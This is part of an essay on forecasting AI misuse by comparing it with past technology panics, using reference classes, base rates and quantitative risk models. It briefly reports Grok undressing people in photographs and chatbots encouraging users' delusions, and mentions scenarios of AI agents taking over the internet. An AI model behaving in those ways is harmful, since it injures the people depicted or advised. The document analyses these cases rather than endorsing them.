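The figures in the table can't be added up or ranked against each other. Advertising money measures effort, the IWF's count covers only what its analysts found, and the FBI's total depends on what victims noticed. But the figures do show that the early warnings were not generally false alarms, since most of the misuse they described now happens, and that forecasters did not reliably know which kinds would matter most.

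As with the encryption predictions, how accurate these predictions look depends on when someone checks them. The 2018 predictions reached their deadline in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. A forecaster who assessed them then would have found some voice fraud and plenty of state surveillance, but no clear case of AI running a hacking campaign. The forecaster could reasonably have called automated hacking a false alarm, but that judgment would have been wrong within three years.

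Public attention was a poor guide to where the harm would be. In January 2024, the month of the fake Biden call and the World Economic Forum's warning, fake sexual images of Taylor Swift also spread on X, and one drew about 47 million views before the site removed it. This also made headlines, but most people took it as a story about a celebrity, even though fake sexual images of schoolgirls in Almendralejo had spread four months earlier.

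## When does the panic record make AI misuse look too unlikely, and when too likely?

The record of past panics can lead forecasters to underestimate or overestimate the risk of AI misuse. A base rate taken from the panics over comic books and video games will be too low if AI is dangerous in ways those products never were. A forecaster who thinks mainly of ransomware may overestimate the risk, because criminals who use AI still face some of the obstacles they faced without it.

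### Warnings from the people who build AI

Most people who raised the alarm about comics, games and internet pornography had no part in making them. Fredric Wertham was a psychiatrist, David Grossman a retired army officer and James Exon a senator. By contrast, many of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who build it, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, including misuse.

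Insiders know the technology well and usually have a financial reason to play down its risks. In the 1880s, Thomas Edison warned Americans about the alternating current that his rival George Westinghouse sold, but insisted that his own direct current was safe. Chief executives much more rarely say that their own products could help someone build a weapon. Allan Mazur's study of old health warnings also gives some reason to trust researchers, since warnings from working scientists proved true more often than those from officials or campaigners.

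In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) interpret warnings by AI companies' executives and investors about their own software as marketing. They call the alarm about AI an inverted moral panic, because the warnings come from insiders, whereas in Cohen's account outsiders condemn a despised group. A company that says its product could end civilisation is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful. Fear could also lead to licensing rules that large companies can afford and their smaller competitors can't.

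Virtual reality is a precedent for this view. Jaron Lanier, who was selling virtual reality goggles, compared the technology to LSD, which made it sound exciting as well as dangerous.

It is harder to show that talk of catastrophe caused the investment boom. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted investors and made other people worry about where AI was heading. Luccioni and LaCroix also say that such talk distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this and found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). Their finding is about individuals, so governments and research funders could still be distracted.

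Both sides can cite the document that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, but it is weak evidence for either. In it, the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Risks took up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. The law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, so the warning was not ordinary advertising. But lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, because investors may sue over one that the company left out. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words on risk in Anthropic's filing and 15,600 in Meta's. The quantum-computing company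 Quantinuum's filing had 50,400, even though few people expect its computers to threaten human survival.

Better evidence would be something that only a sincere company would do. A company that was only boasting would dwell on weapons and expert hacking, which make its product sound powerful, and say little about fake nude pictures, which only make it sound sordid. It would also drop its warnings when they began to cost it sales. Internal messages disclosed in a lawsuit would be particularly useful, because they would show whether executives say the same things in private.

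Anthropic gave up some sales in April 2026, when it offered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to only a few major technology companies because of its skill at hacking. Restricting a product can make it more desirable, so the restriction doesn't settle the company's motives. But independent evaluations found big advances in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. The warning about hacking was therefore well founded, even if it was also good publicity.

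Predictions with dates are useful for the same reason. According to Ortutay, Amodei warned in September 2026, about a month before the filing, that within a year, and perhaps within six months, an AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to take over the whole internet. Anyone can check in September 2027 whether AI came close to that.

Insiders also disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could cause human extinction. Amodei complains in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible people got the most attention in 2023 and 2024, and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. A forecaster who takes a base rate from outsiders' alarms should raise it a little when insiders give the warning, and much more when independent tests support that warning.

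### Did anyone expect trains to end the world?

The venture capitalist Sarah Guo told a panel in December 2024 that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity to be the end of the world. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who is worried about AI, looked for such predictions in her post *Are AI Safetyists Crying Wolf?* and found nobody who had expected trains or electricity to cause human extinction. Some Victorian doctors did think the speed and jolting of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers were furious about overhead wires in 1889 after one killed a lineman, John Feeks, in full view of the street.

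If she is right, the fact that those old fears didn't come true is very weak evidence about whether AI could cause extinction. But her search was limited, and she was arguing for one side. She relied on web searches and a long exchange with a chatbot, which would miss any sermon or pamphlet that isn't online. She looked at only a handful of technologies and acknowledged that she could not be exhaustive.

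Other technologies did make people fear the end of the world, including some experts in those fields, who were wrong or at least premature. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that this was practically impossible, and the tests proved him right. K. Eric Drexler, the leading advocate of molecular nanotechnology, warned of grey goo. Known physics could settle Teller's question, but no comparable calculation exists for AI.

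Most warnings about AI misuse don't mention extinction, so the search matters less for them. Forecasters would do better to ask whether the old alarm was about people who already wanted to do harm. The warning about extortion by encryption was about such people, unlike the fear of railway madness.

### One disaster in a hundred alarms

The average alarm can deserve a lot of attention even if most alarms are false. In a hypothetical set of 100 alarms about new technologies, 95 are followed by no harm, four by 10 units of harm each, and one by 10,000 units.

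- median harm: 0
- mean harm: (95 × 0 + 4 × 10 + 1 × 10,000) ÷ 100 = 100.4

The typical alarm came to nothing, but a few rare events account for most of the harm, a pattern called a *heavy tail*. An insurer who set premiums based on the typical alarm would go bankrupt. The pattern is also easy to overlook, because someone who investigated 20 of these alarms at random would miss the disaster four times out of five.

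The same arithmetic can make a risk look far too large. If the disaster was never possible, the mean falls from 100.4 to 0.4, so the estimate was about 250 times too high. Anyone can produce a frightening average by multiplying a made-up probability by an enormous number of deaths. A forecaster therefore needs some evidence that such a disaster is possible.

The best evidence that the panic record understates a risk is that the harm can spread without further effort from the attacker. Viruses spread this way, and the 1918 flu killed tens of millions of people. Malicious software can too, as NotPetya did when it spread beyond Ukraine. A fraudster with a cloned voice, however, still has to deceive each victim. Past totals are therefore a reasonable guide to fraud but a poor guide to biological attacks, where one successful attack could do more harm than everything in the record.

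For extinction, there is a further problem, because no survivor could write it down. Suppose that humanity had developed ten technologies and each had a 10% chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all ten would be:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35, or 35%

If humanity survived ten technologies that caused alarm, its historians would find ten alarms and no extinctions, whether or not any of the technologies could have caused one. The lack of past extinctions is therefore much less reassuring than it seems.

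Smaller catastrophes don't have this problem, because survivors would record them. No technology has yet caused a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, which is some evidence against very high estimates of the danger. The problem hardly affects most AI misuse either, since people who lose their savings can still report it to the police.

### Many uses, and defenders who have them too

Most earlier alarms were about one kind of harm, but the same AI system can write a phishing email, translate a ransom note and look for flaws in a bank's software. If there were twelve kinds of AI misuse and each had an independent 10% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one would do so is:

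1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 0.72, or 72%

The 10% would be right for any single kind of AI misuse, but a forecaster who applied it to misuse as a whole would be much too optimistic. The overall figure would be lower than 72%, though, because the kinds are not independent. Stricter checks on bank transfers could stop several of them at once.

The list of kinds of misuse is also bound to be incomplete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warns that AI will gain abilities nobody considered in advance. He wrote this in December 2026, days after advances in codebreaking had led the US government and eight large technology companies to urge a rapid switch to quantum-resistant encryption. The early neglect of fake sexual images supports his general point.

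AI also improves quickly, so a study of what criminals can do with it may be out of date within months. But the people defending computers get the improvements too. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that programs called fuzzers have for years been better than people at finding some flaws. A fuzzer feeds software huge numbers of strange inputs to see what makes it crash. Anyone, including criminals, could download one, yet fuzzers became a standard tool of defence. Defenders can also examine their own systems from the inside.

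Researchers disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine arguments that it favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders. An article in Lawfare argues that attackers rely on deception and defenders on detection, and that automation helps detection more. The article also found little evidence that AI had let any government carry out an attack that was impossible before. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* disagrees, citing a simulated break-in by Mythos that would have taken a human 10 hours. A simulated attack is a proxy for a real one, as noise blasts were for violence in the video game experiments, but it is a much closer proxy.

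Even if AI helps attackers and defenders find software flaws equally well, someone still has to install the fixes. In *Anthropic Mythos*, Blank (2026) expects the best-protected companies to fix their software while many smaller organisations leave theirs unfixed for years. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. The danger is therefore likely to be greatest in the years before ordinary organisations catch up.

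Defenders may have a harder time in biology than in software, because a software company can send a repair to a million computers overnight, whereas testing a vaccine and giving it to a million people takes months. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt 1* reports that people who work on biosecurity often say attackers have the advantage, although better technology could change that. The reassuring history of fuzzers therefore shouldn't lower anyone's estimate of the risk from biological weapons.

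### Why frightening precedents can mislead

Making something deceptive is usually easier than getting people to see it. If a propagandist uses AI to write 10,000 false stories a month instead of 100, readers won't spend a hundred times as long reading them. The Iranian operatives whom OpenAI caught in 2026 could produce articles easily, but they still needed real news outlets to reach an audience. Forecasters who look only at how much easier fakes have become to make will overestimate the harm to elections.

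This obstacle protects the public better than it protects individuals. A fake nude picture of a 14-year-old can do great harm even if only her classmates see it, and a telephone fraudster has to fool only one person. The fraudster's main obstacle is collecting the money without getting caught. In 2012 Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that thieves already had more stolen bank passwords than they could use, because they were short of "mules", people who let criminals move stolen money through their accounts. AI does little to remove this shortage, but cryptocurrency has made it less important.

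Criminals may also switch to AI without committing more crimes. Suppose a country had 1,000 scams last year, none of them using AI, and 1,050 this year, 300 of them using AI. A newspaper could report 300 AI scams, but the total rose by only 50. The other 250 may be old scams with a new tool. But if better policing would otherwise have cut the total to 800, AI would have added 250. The FBI's count of complaints involving AI is like the 300 in this example, because it measures how often AI played a part, not how many crimes it caused.

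Crime reports can rise because more victims come forward, even if crime itself has not increased. If there are 10,000 victims every year and the share who report it rises from 5% to 10%, reports double from 500 to 1,000. This is a particular danger with AI because agencies have only recently begun to ask about it. Victim surveys are better than counts of reports for following a trend, provided the question stays the same each time.

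### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the best-developed argument for expecting AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies. Their term "normal" covers technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI's effects to arrive over decades, because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit from it. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

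The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to advance much faster, replied that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI is adopted. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a survey in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, although hospitals are among the most cautious institutions. Another survey found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

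Institutions adopt technology slowly, but that is not much comfort about misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan have since said explicitly that an attacker can skip the slow adoption process. Criminals do take time to learn, as they did with drones and ransomware, but they needed years rather than decades once they had a working tool.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about misuse, which starts from the fact that the same request can be harmless or criminal. Someone planning a phishing attack might ask a chatbot to summarise an employee's public posts and then write a persuasive email to her. A marketing company could ask for the same things. The chatbot can't distinguish between them, so it must either frustrate honest users by refusing or help some criminals by agreeing. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think the main defences have to lie outside the AI system. For phishing, these are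 email filters, browsers that block dangerous sites, and staff training. For biological weapons, they include checks by the companies that sell the materials.

This argument is convincing for phishing, but less so when the purpose of a request is obvious. An AI system can refuse to undress a stranger in a photograph without knowing who is asking. When Grok began undressing people in photographs on a huge scale, the most direct remedy was for X to stop it, because taking down millions of pictures afterwards would have been too late for the women in them. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept that safeguards inside AI systems can slow down casual wrongdoers.

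The AI Futures Project objects that ordinary security works only against ordinary attackers. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided attackers into Mossad (Israel's spy agency) and everyone else. In the joke, a good password stops everyone except Mossad, which nothing can stop. The group was mainly worried about a superintelligent AI acting on its own, which is not misuse. Its objection applies to misuse only if AI gives common criminals skills close to a spy agency's. Anthropic's tests of Mythos make that easier to imagine, though as of autumn 2026 most known AI-assisted criminals still depended on weak passwords and gullible victims.

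Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI risk has "no useful reference class", so nobody can put a meaningful probability on a catastrophe. Sceptics who call AI a "normal" technology tend to overlook this. If no past cases are similar enough to AI to calculate the risk of catastrophe, the history of false alarms can't show that the risk is low.

The AI Futures Project replies that people have to make decisions about such risks anyway. Forecasters disagree by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war, yet few people conclude that governments should ignore it. The project's main example is an article that the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on 3 March 2020. Cowen contrasted "growthers", who expected Covid-19 to keep spreading exponentially, with "base-raters", who doubted it because the world seldom changes that fast. The growthers were right, but the project admits that it could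 have chosen a scare that came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. The base-raters had also picked a poor reference class. Flu pandemics had occurred in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so the base rate of pandemics among new viruses already spreading between countries would have been much higher than the rate for ordinary months.

Other critics think the comparison with past technologies fails because AI may begin to improve itself. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, admires the original essay but observes that cars never turned themselves into fighter jets. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects don't prove that AI is continuous with earlier inventions. That is logically fair, but a forecaster still needs a reason to expect a break with the past, and rapid self-improvement would be one.

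Predicting what the next AI model can do is only part of forecasting misuse. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the 2021 predictions of Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, were remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. They add that feared harms such as election manipulation had not appeared when they wrote, while the chatbots that encouraged some users' delusions surprised nearly everyone.

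By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had moved closer to some of their critics. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. They still think institutions will limit how fast AI changes society, and they call resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from attacks, the most neglected defence. Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism about misuse has always depended on somebody building that defence, and in May 2026 they described American policy on it as underwhelming. Anyone who quotes them to show that AI misuse will stay small is leaving out that condition, just as people leave out the condition in Kennedy's forecast about nuclear weapons.

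### Which way each difference pushes the estimate

| Feature | Direction of error | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders give the warning | The panic record understates the risk if the insiders are right | Look for independent tests, costly restraint and dated predictions |
| Old alarms made smaller claims | The record says little about extinction, in either direction | Compare what each warning predicted, word for word |
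| Heavy tail | The record understates the risk | Ask whether the harm can spread without more work by the attacker |
| Nobody survives to record an extinction | The record understates the risk of extinction, but not of fraud | Count near misses and smaller disasters |
| Many kinds of misuse | A base rate for one harm understates the chance of at least one | Forecast each kind separately, then combine them |
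| Defenders also have AI | Precedents from before AI can overstate the risk, especially in computing | Measure how long ordinary organisations take to install repairs |
| Deception is hard to distribute | Counts of fakes overstate the harm | Count the people deceived, not the fakes |
| Offenders switch tools | Counts of AI crimes overstate what AI added | Compare total crime with what it would have been without AI |
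| Adoption takes time | Precedents overstate the risk in the first few years | Find out what criminals still lack |
| Better reporting | Trends in reports overstate the growth in harm | Use repeated victim surveys |

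## How should a forecaster use the record?

A forecaster who wants to estimate a probability from past alarms has to decide which alarms to count, and that decision can affect the estimate more than any later calculation. Take a prediction of a new kind of AI-assisted fraud as an example. Allan Mazur judged 18 of the 31 old health warnings he studied to be valid, which would suggest a 58% chance that the prediction will come true. Six of the seven predictions from 2018 that can be judged came true in some form, which would suggest 86%. A list of panics about jazz, comics and video games would suggest a chance close to zero.

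### Which cases belong together?

Every event belongs to many classes, and an outcome can be common in one and rare in another. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. For example, an insurer estimating the chance that a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons will die within ten years would get a much lower figure from the records of marathon runners than from the records of smokers.

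The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in a 2007 paper, *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, that the reference class problem affects almost every theory of probability, including those that don't rely on counting cases. He proposed treating all probabilities as conditional. The man has one chance of dying given that he smokes and another given that he runs, but no single chance that holds however he is described. This removes the logical puzzle, but the insurer still has to decide which number to use.

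Insurers have enough data to mostly solve the practical problem of choosing a reference class. They can look up records of smokers who run, and they find out within a few years whether their prices were right. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. Someone forecasting AI misuse is much closer to the single case.

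### Reference class tennis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained in 2010 about how people were using the outside view. His essay *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* accepts that it works well for homework. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is also when they said they usually finished such work. They would have forecast better by using their past record and ignoring their plans.

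Yudkowsky's opponents were applying the same method to AI that improves itself. One of them grouped it with all past beliefs that a new world was coming, which he said had a 0% success rate. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with the arrival of farming and industry, and estimated that the economy might begin to double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would pick the origin of life. He called this kind of argument "reference class tennis" because each side can always answer with another class.

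He objected even more when people then treated their chosen class as settling the question and dismissed further argument as showing off. Ignoring further arguments is reasonable for homework, because this month's essay is about as similar to past essays as they are to each other, but farming, industry and self-improving AI have much less in common.

Hanson replied that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to end the discussion. His *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) also answers the claim that AI has no precedent by suggesting a look at other occasions when someone predicted an event and said that nothing like it had ever happened. This is a clever reference class, but someone would have to compile the cases, and failed predictions are easier to find than successful ones that people have forgotten.

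"Technology" is a poor reference class for forecasting misuse because it includes both hairpins and nerve gas. People who say that every new technology was feared and turned out fine are relying on this class, and they usually leave out weapons, which are the most relevant part when the question is whether people will use a tool to hurt someone.

A broad class has the advantage of containing more cases. If the harm occurred in one of three cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 91%. If it occurred in 100 of 300, the range shrinks to about 28% to 39%. But extra cases help only if they resemble the new one. If 297 of the 300 are unlike it, the estimate will be precise but will mostly reflect the rate of harm from unrelated technologies.

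### Using several classes at once

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff argues that disputes over which reference class to use, known as "reference class tennis", are informative and don't invalidate the method. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of their base rates suggests a reasonable range. The spread also shows which classes a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low estimate.

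Below, two forecasters estimate the chance that a newly predicted kind of AI misuse will cause measurable harm within ten years. They accept the same three base rates but weight them differently. All figures are illustrative.

| Class | Base rate | Sceptic's weight | Worried forecaster's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media panics | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| Tools that can be used as weapons | 40% | 30% | 40% |
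| Online crime | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| Weighted estimate | | about 29% | about 52% |

If each forecaster had picked a single reference class, one could have said 5% and the other 70%. Averaging across classes brings their forecasts much closer together and makes their disagreement easier to discuss. The sceptic now has to explain why using a chatbot for fraud is more like a teenager reading a comic than like using email for fraud.

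Averaging can't correct bad base rates, and the result can depend heavily on the kind of average. Freitas-Groff combined base rates from several reference classes to estimate the chance that AI more capable than people would cause human extinction within ten years. An ordinary weighted average gave about 1%. A geometric mean, which gives very small numbers much more influence, gave about 0.007%, roughly 150 times less.

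### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

One of Freitas-Groff's classes consists of inventions that people might reasonably have feared would end humanity. He went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked those for which he could construct a story to support that fear. None of them caused extinction, so the raw base rate is zero, but even a hundred such cases can't prove that the next invention is safe.

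He therefore started with a *prior*, a belief about the rate before looking at the cases. His was the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which has an average of 50%. In the arithmetic, it acts as if he had already seen half an extinction and half a survival. With no extinctions in n cases, the estimate becomes:

(0 + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1) = 1/(2n + 2)

He counted the inventions in three ways, and the results for the ten years after an invention were very different. The numbers of cases below were calculated backwards from his estimates.

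| What he counted | Number of cases | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Individual inventions | about 91 | 0.5% |
| Categories of invention | 10 | 4.5% |
| Past inventions, estimated from the share of emerging technologies that seem threatening | about 7.5 | 5.9% |

The highest of the three estimates is about eleven times the lowest, even though all three come from the same history. For example, a forecaster could count dynamite and the hydrogen bomb as separate inventions, and so as two tests that humanity survived, or group them as explosives and count only one.

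The choice of prior matters even more. One forecaster could start from a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate as equally likely. Another might use Beta(0.01, 0.99), which has an average of 1%.

| Prior | Estimate from 10 cases | Estimate from 91 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 0.09% | 0.01% |

With only ten cases, changing the prior can change the answer about 90-fold. The history itself rules out very little. Freitas-Groff calculated that even if each category of invention had a 37% chance of causing extinction, humanity would still survive ten of them 1% of the time:

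(1 − 0.37)^10 ≈ 0.01

He thinks his estimates from past inventions are probably too high, because they start from even odds and ignore the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived. He calls the exercise rough and asks readers not to treat it as definitive.

These estimates also say very little about ordinary misuse, because they count only extinctions. Suppose that criminals or armies had used six of the ten categories to do serious harm. With six cases of harm instead of none, the same formula gives a very different answer:

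(6 + 0.5) ÷ (10 + 1) ≈ 0.59, or 59%

A sceptic who quotes the 4.5% to show that AI misuse is unlikely has used the right history to answer the wrong question.

### Correcting a list for selection

Most lists of past alarms favour either foolish fears or vindicated warnings, and a forecaster can adjust for this. Let q be the share of alarms on the list that came true, and let s be how many times likelier a false alarm was to get onto the list than a true one. Each true alarm on the list then stands for s times as many unlisted cases as each false one, so the share of all alarms that came true is:

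true share = sq ÷ (sq + 1 − q)

If 10% of the listed alarms came true and false alarms were five times as likely to be listed, the correction raises the base rate to 36%:

(5 × 0.1) ÷ (5 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.36

If the compiler preferred warnings that came true, so that false alarms were only a fifth as likely to be listed, the same 10% falls to 2%:

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02

These values of s are illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured the real value for any popular list of technology panics, though it would not be very hard. A researcher could collect every warning about a new technology that one newspaper printed in 1995, score them all, and check which appear on the popular lists.

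The correction also magnifies mistakes in judging which alarms came true. If a list has 20 alarms and two came true, q is 10% and the corrected share is 36%. If a stricter judge counts only one, the corrected share falls to 21%, and if a more generous judge counts three, it rises to 47%. A forecaster should therefore calculate the share more than once, counting doubtful cases such as the Y2K bug as true alarms in one calculation and false alarms in another. The formula can't account for harms that nobody predicted, because they were never on the list of alarms.

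### Adjusting for the case in hand

The corrected base rate is a starting point, but a particular warning about AI may be more or less likely to come true than the average alarm. Forecasters can adjust for the warning's features with a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common a feature is among true alarms than among false ones. If independent tests had supported 60% of past alarms that came true but only 30% of those that didn't, the ratio for that feature would be 2.

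The adjustment is easiest with odds. A probability of 36% is odds of about 5 to 9, meaning five true alarms for every nine false ones. Multiplying by a likelihood ratio of 2 gives 10 to 9:

10 ÷ (10 + 9) ≈ 0.53, or 53%

Evidence can also lower the estimate. If criminals still lack something they need, such as a safe way to collect the money, a forecaster might use a ratio of 0.5, which would bring the odds back to 5 to 9. These ratios are illustrative too, and no one has measured ratios for most of the features that distinguish AI from past cases.

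Mazur's study comes closest to supplying a likelihood ratio. In it, scientists' warnings proved true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. The likelihood ratio for a scientist's warning is the odds that it is true divided by the odds for all warnings, so that comparison doesn't make it 2. Suppose 80% of the scientists' warnings were true, which is odds of 4 to 1. The odds for all 31 warnings in the study were 18 to 13, or about 1.4 to 1, so a warning from a scientist would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.9.

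The most common mistake is counting the same evidence several times. Suppose an AI company issues a warning, newspapers report it and politicians repeat it. A forecaster who gives each of these a likelihood ratio of 2 would move from odds of 5 to 9 to odds of 40 to 9, or 82%. But if the newspapers and politicians know only what the company told them, the warning should count once, which gives odds of 10 to 9, or 53%.

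### Asking a question with a number for an answer

So far, the calculations have estimated whether an alarm will come true, without saying how much harm will follow. "Will AI misuse be harmful?" is a bad question for a forecaster, because the answer is already yes and the question leaves out how much. A better one breaks the harm into parts:

harm = attempts × success rate × harm per success

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), who work mostly at the nonprofit SaferAI, recommend a similar approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They further divide attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes per year. They also estimate the harm without AI first, to work out how much AI adds. They prefer numbers to words like "significantly" because numbers can turn out to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly totals don't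 move, modelers know they have to change it.

A good forecast also names a date, a measure and a level of adoption. For example, a forecaster could estimate the 2027 losses reported in complaints to the FBI that mention AI, assuming criminals make about twice as many approaches with AI as in 2025. The 2025 figures came out in early April 2026, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so the 2027 figures should be available in spring 2028.

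In 2025 there were 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 each. Nobody knows how many approaches the criminals made. If one in 1,000 led to a complaint, they made about 22.4 million. The table starts from these figures, and its last three columns are illustrative.

| | 2025 | Low estimate for 2027 | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches | 22.4 million | 27 million | 45 million | 90 million |
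| Success rate | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.125% | 0.15% |
| Loss per success | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $48,000 |
| Total losses | $0.9 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.3 billion | $6.5 billion |

The middle estimate includes scams that would have happened without AI. If criminals with older tools would have taken 70% of the $2.3 billion, AI added about $0.7 billion. The FBI thinks its 2025 figure may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

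Splitting the question into three factors helps a forecaster see what each past panic is evidence for. The history of email fraud is good evidence of how quickly attempts can grow, and the history of printed guns of how long criminals take to adopt a new tool. The history of violent video games is little help with any of the three.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyber-attack this way. It gives each factor a range and samples thousands of combinations, because the factors are unlikely to all be at their highest at once. In seven of the nine models, AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success.

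Murray and his colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They estimated how much AI would help from its scores on two tests of hacking skill. Neither test measured how well AI can deceive people, which matters particularly for fraud.

### Keeping catastrophes separate

Common and catastrophic misuse need separate forecasts, because a single average hides both. Fraud happens every day, so last year's total is a good starting point for forecasting it. A man-made epidemic might not happen for a century, so a forecast for it has to rely mostly on judgment.

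*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the chance that one person or a very small group would deliberately start an epidemic. It breaks the problem into stages, including how many people have the skill, how many of them would try and how many people would die. The baseline estimate is 0.15% a year. The estimate rises to 1.0% a year if AI systems pass certain thresholds for teaching laboratory skills and planning attacks, and nobody adds new safeguards.

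| | Without such AI | With such AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a dangerous virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Plausible range for that chance | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises 11-fold but the risk rises only about sevenfold, partly because Righetti assumes that people outside biology are less likely to try than trained biologists. The expected deaths are an average over many possible futures. In nearly all of them nobody would die in a given year, and in a few of them millions would.

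The two ranges overlap, so we can't be confident from his model even that the risk is above 1% with such AI or below 1% without it. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed his work and gave somewhat lower estimates, with a median of 0.1% without such AI and 0.6% with it. Their estimates weren't fully independent, because they had already read his analysis, but they suggest that his conclusion doesn't depend on one man's unusual opinions.

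### How accurate are the forecasters?

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 specialists and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, to forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Participants had four months to discuss their reasons and were offered rewards for sharing their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's mind much.

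By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, compared the outcomes with the predictions. Superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

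But both groups overestimated carbon removal, expecting machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 as they actually were. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The best short-term forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the others, so accuracy on these questions didn't show whom to trust about that risk.

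Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, so someone forecasting AI fraud should probably start with the trend and then ask several other people for their estimates.

The rule that nothing will change is much less trustworthy for disasters. It did well in the tournament partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Suppose that a disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year. Someone who always says 0% will look more accurate than someone who correctly says 5% for as long as the luck lasts, and it has a good chance of lasting ten years:

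0.95^10 ≈ 0.60, or 60%

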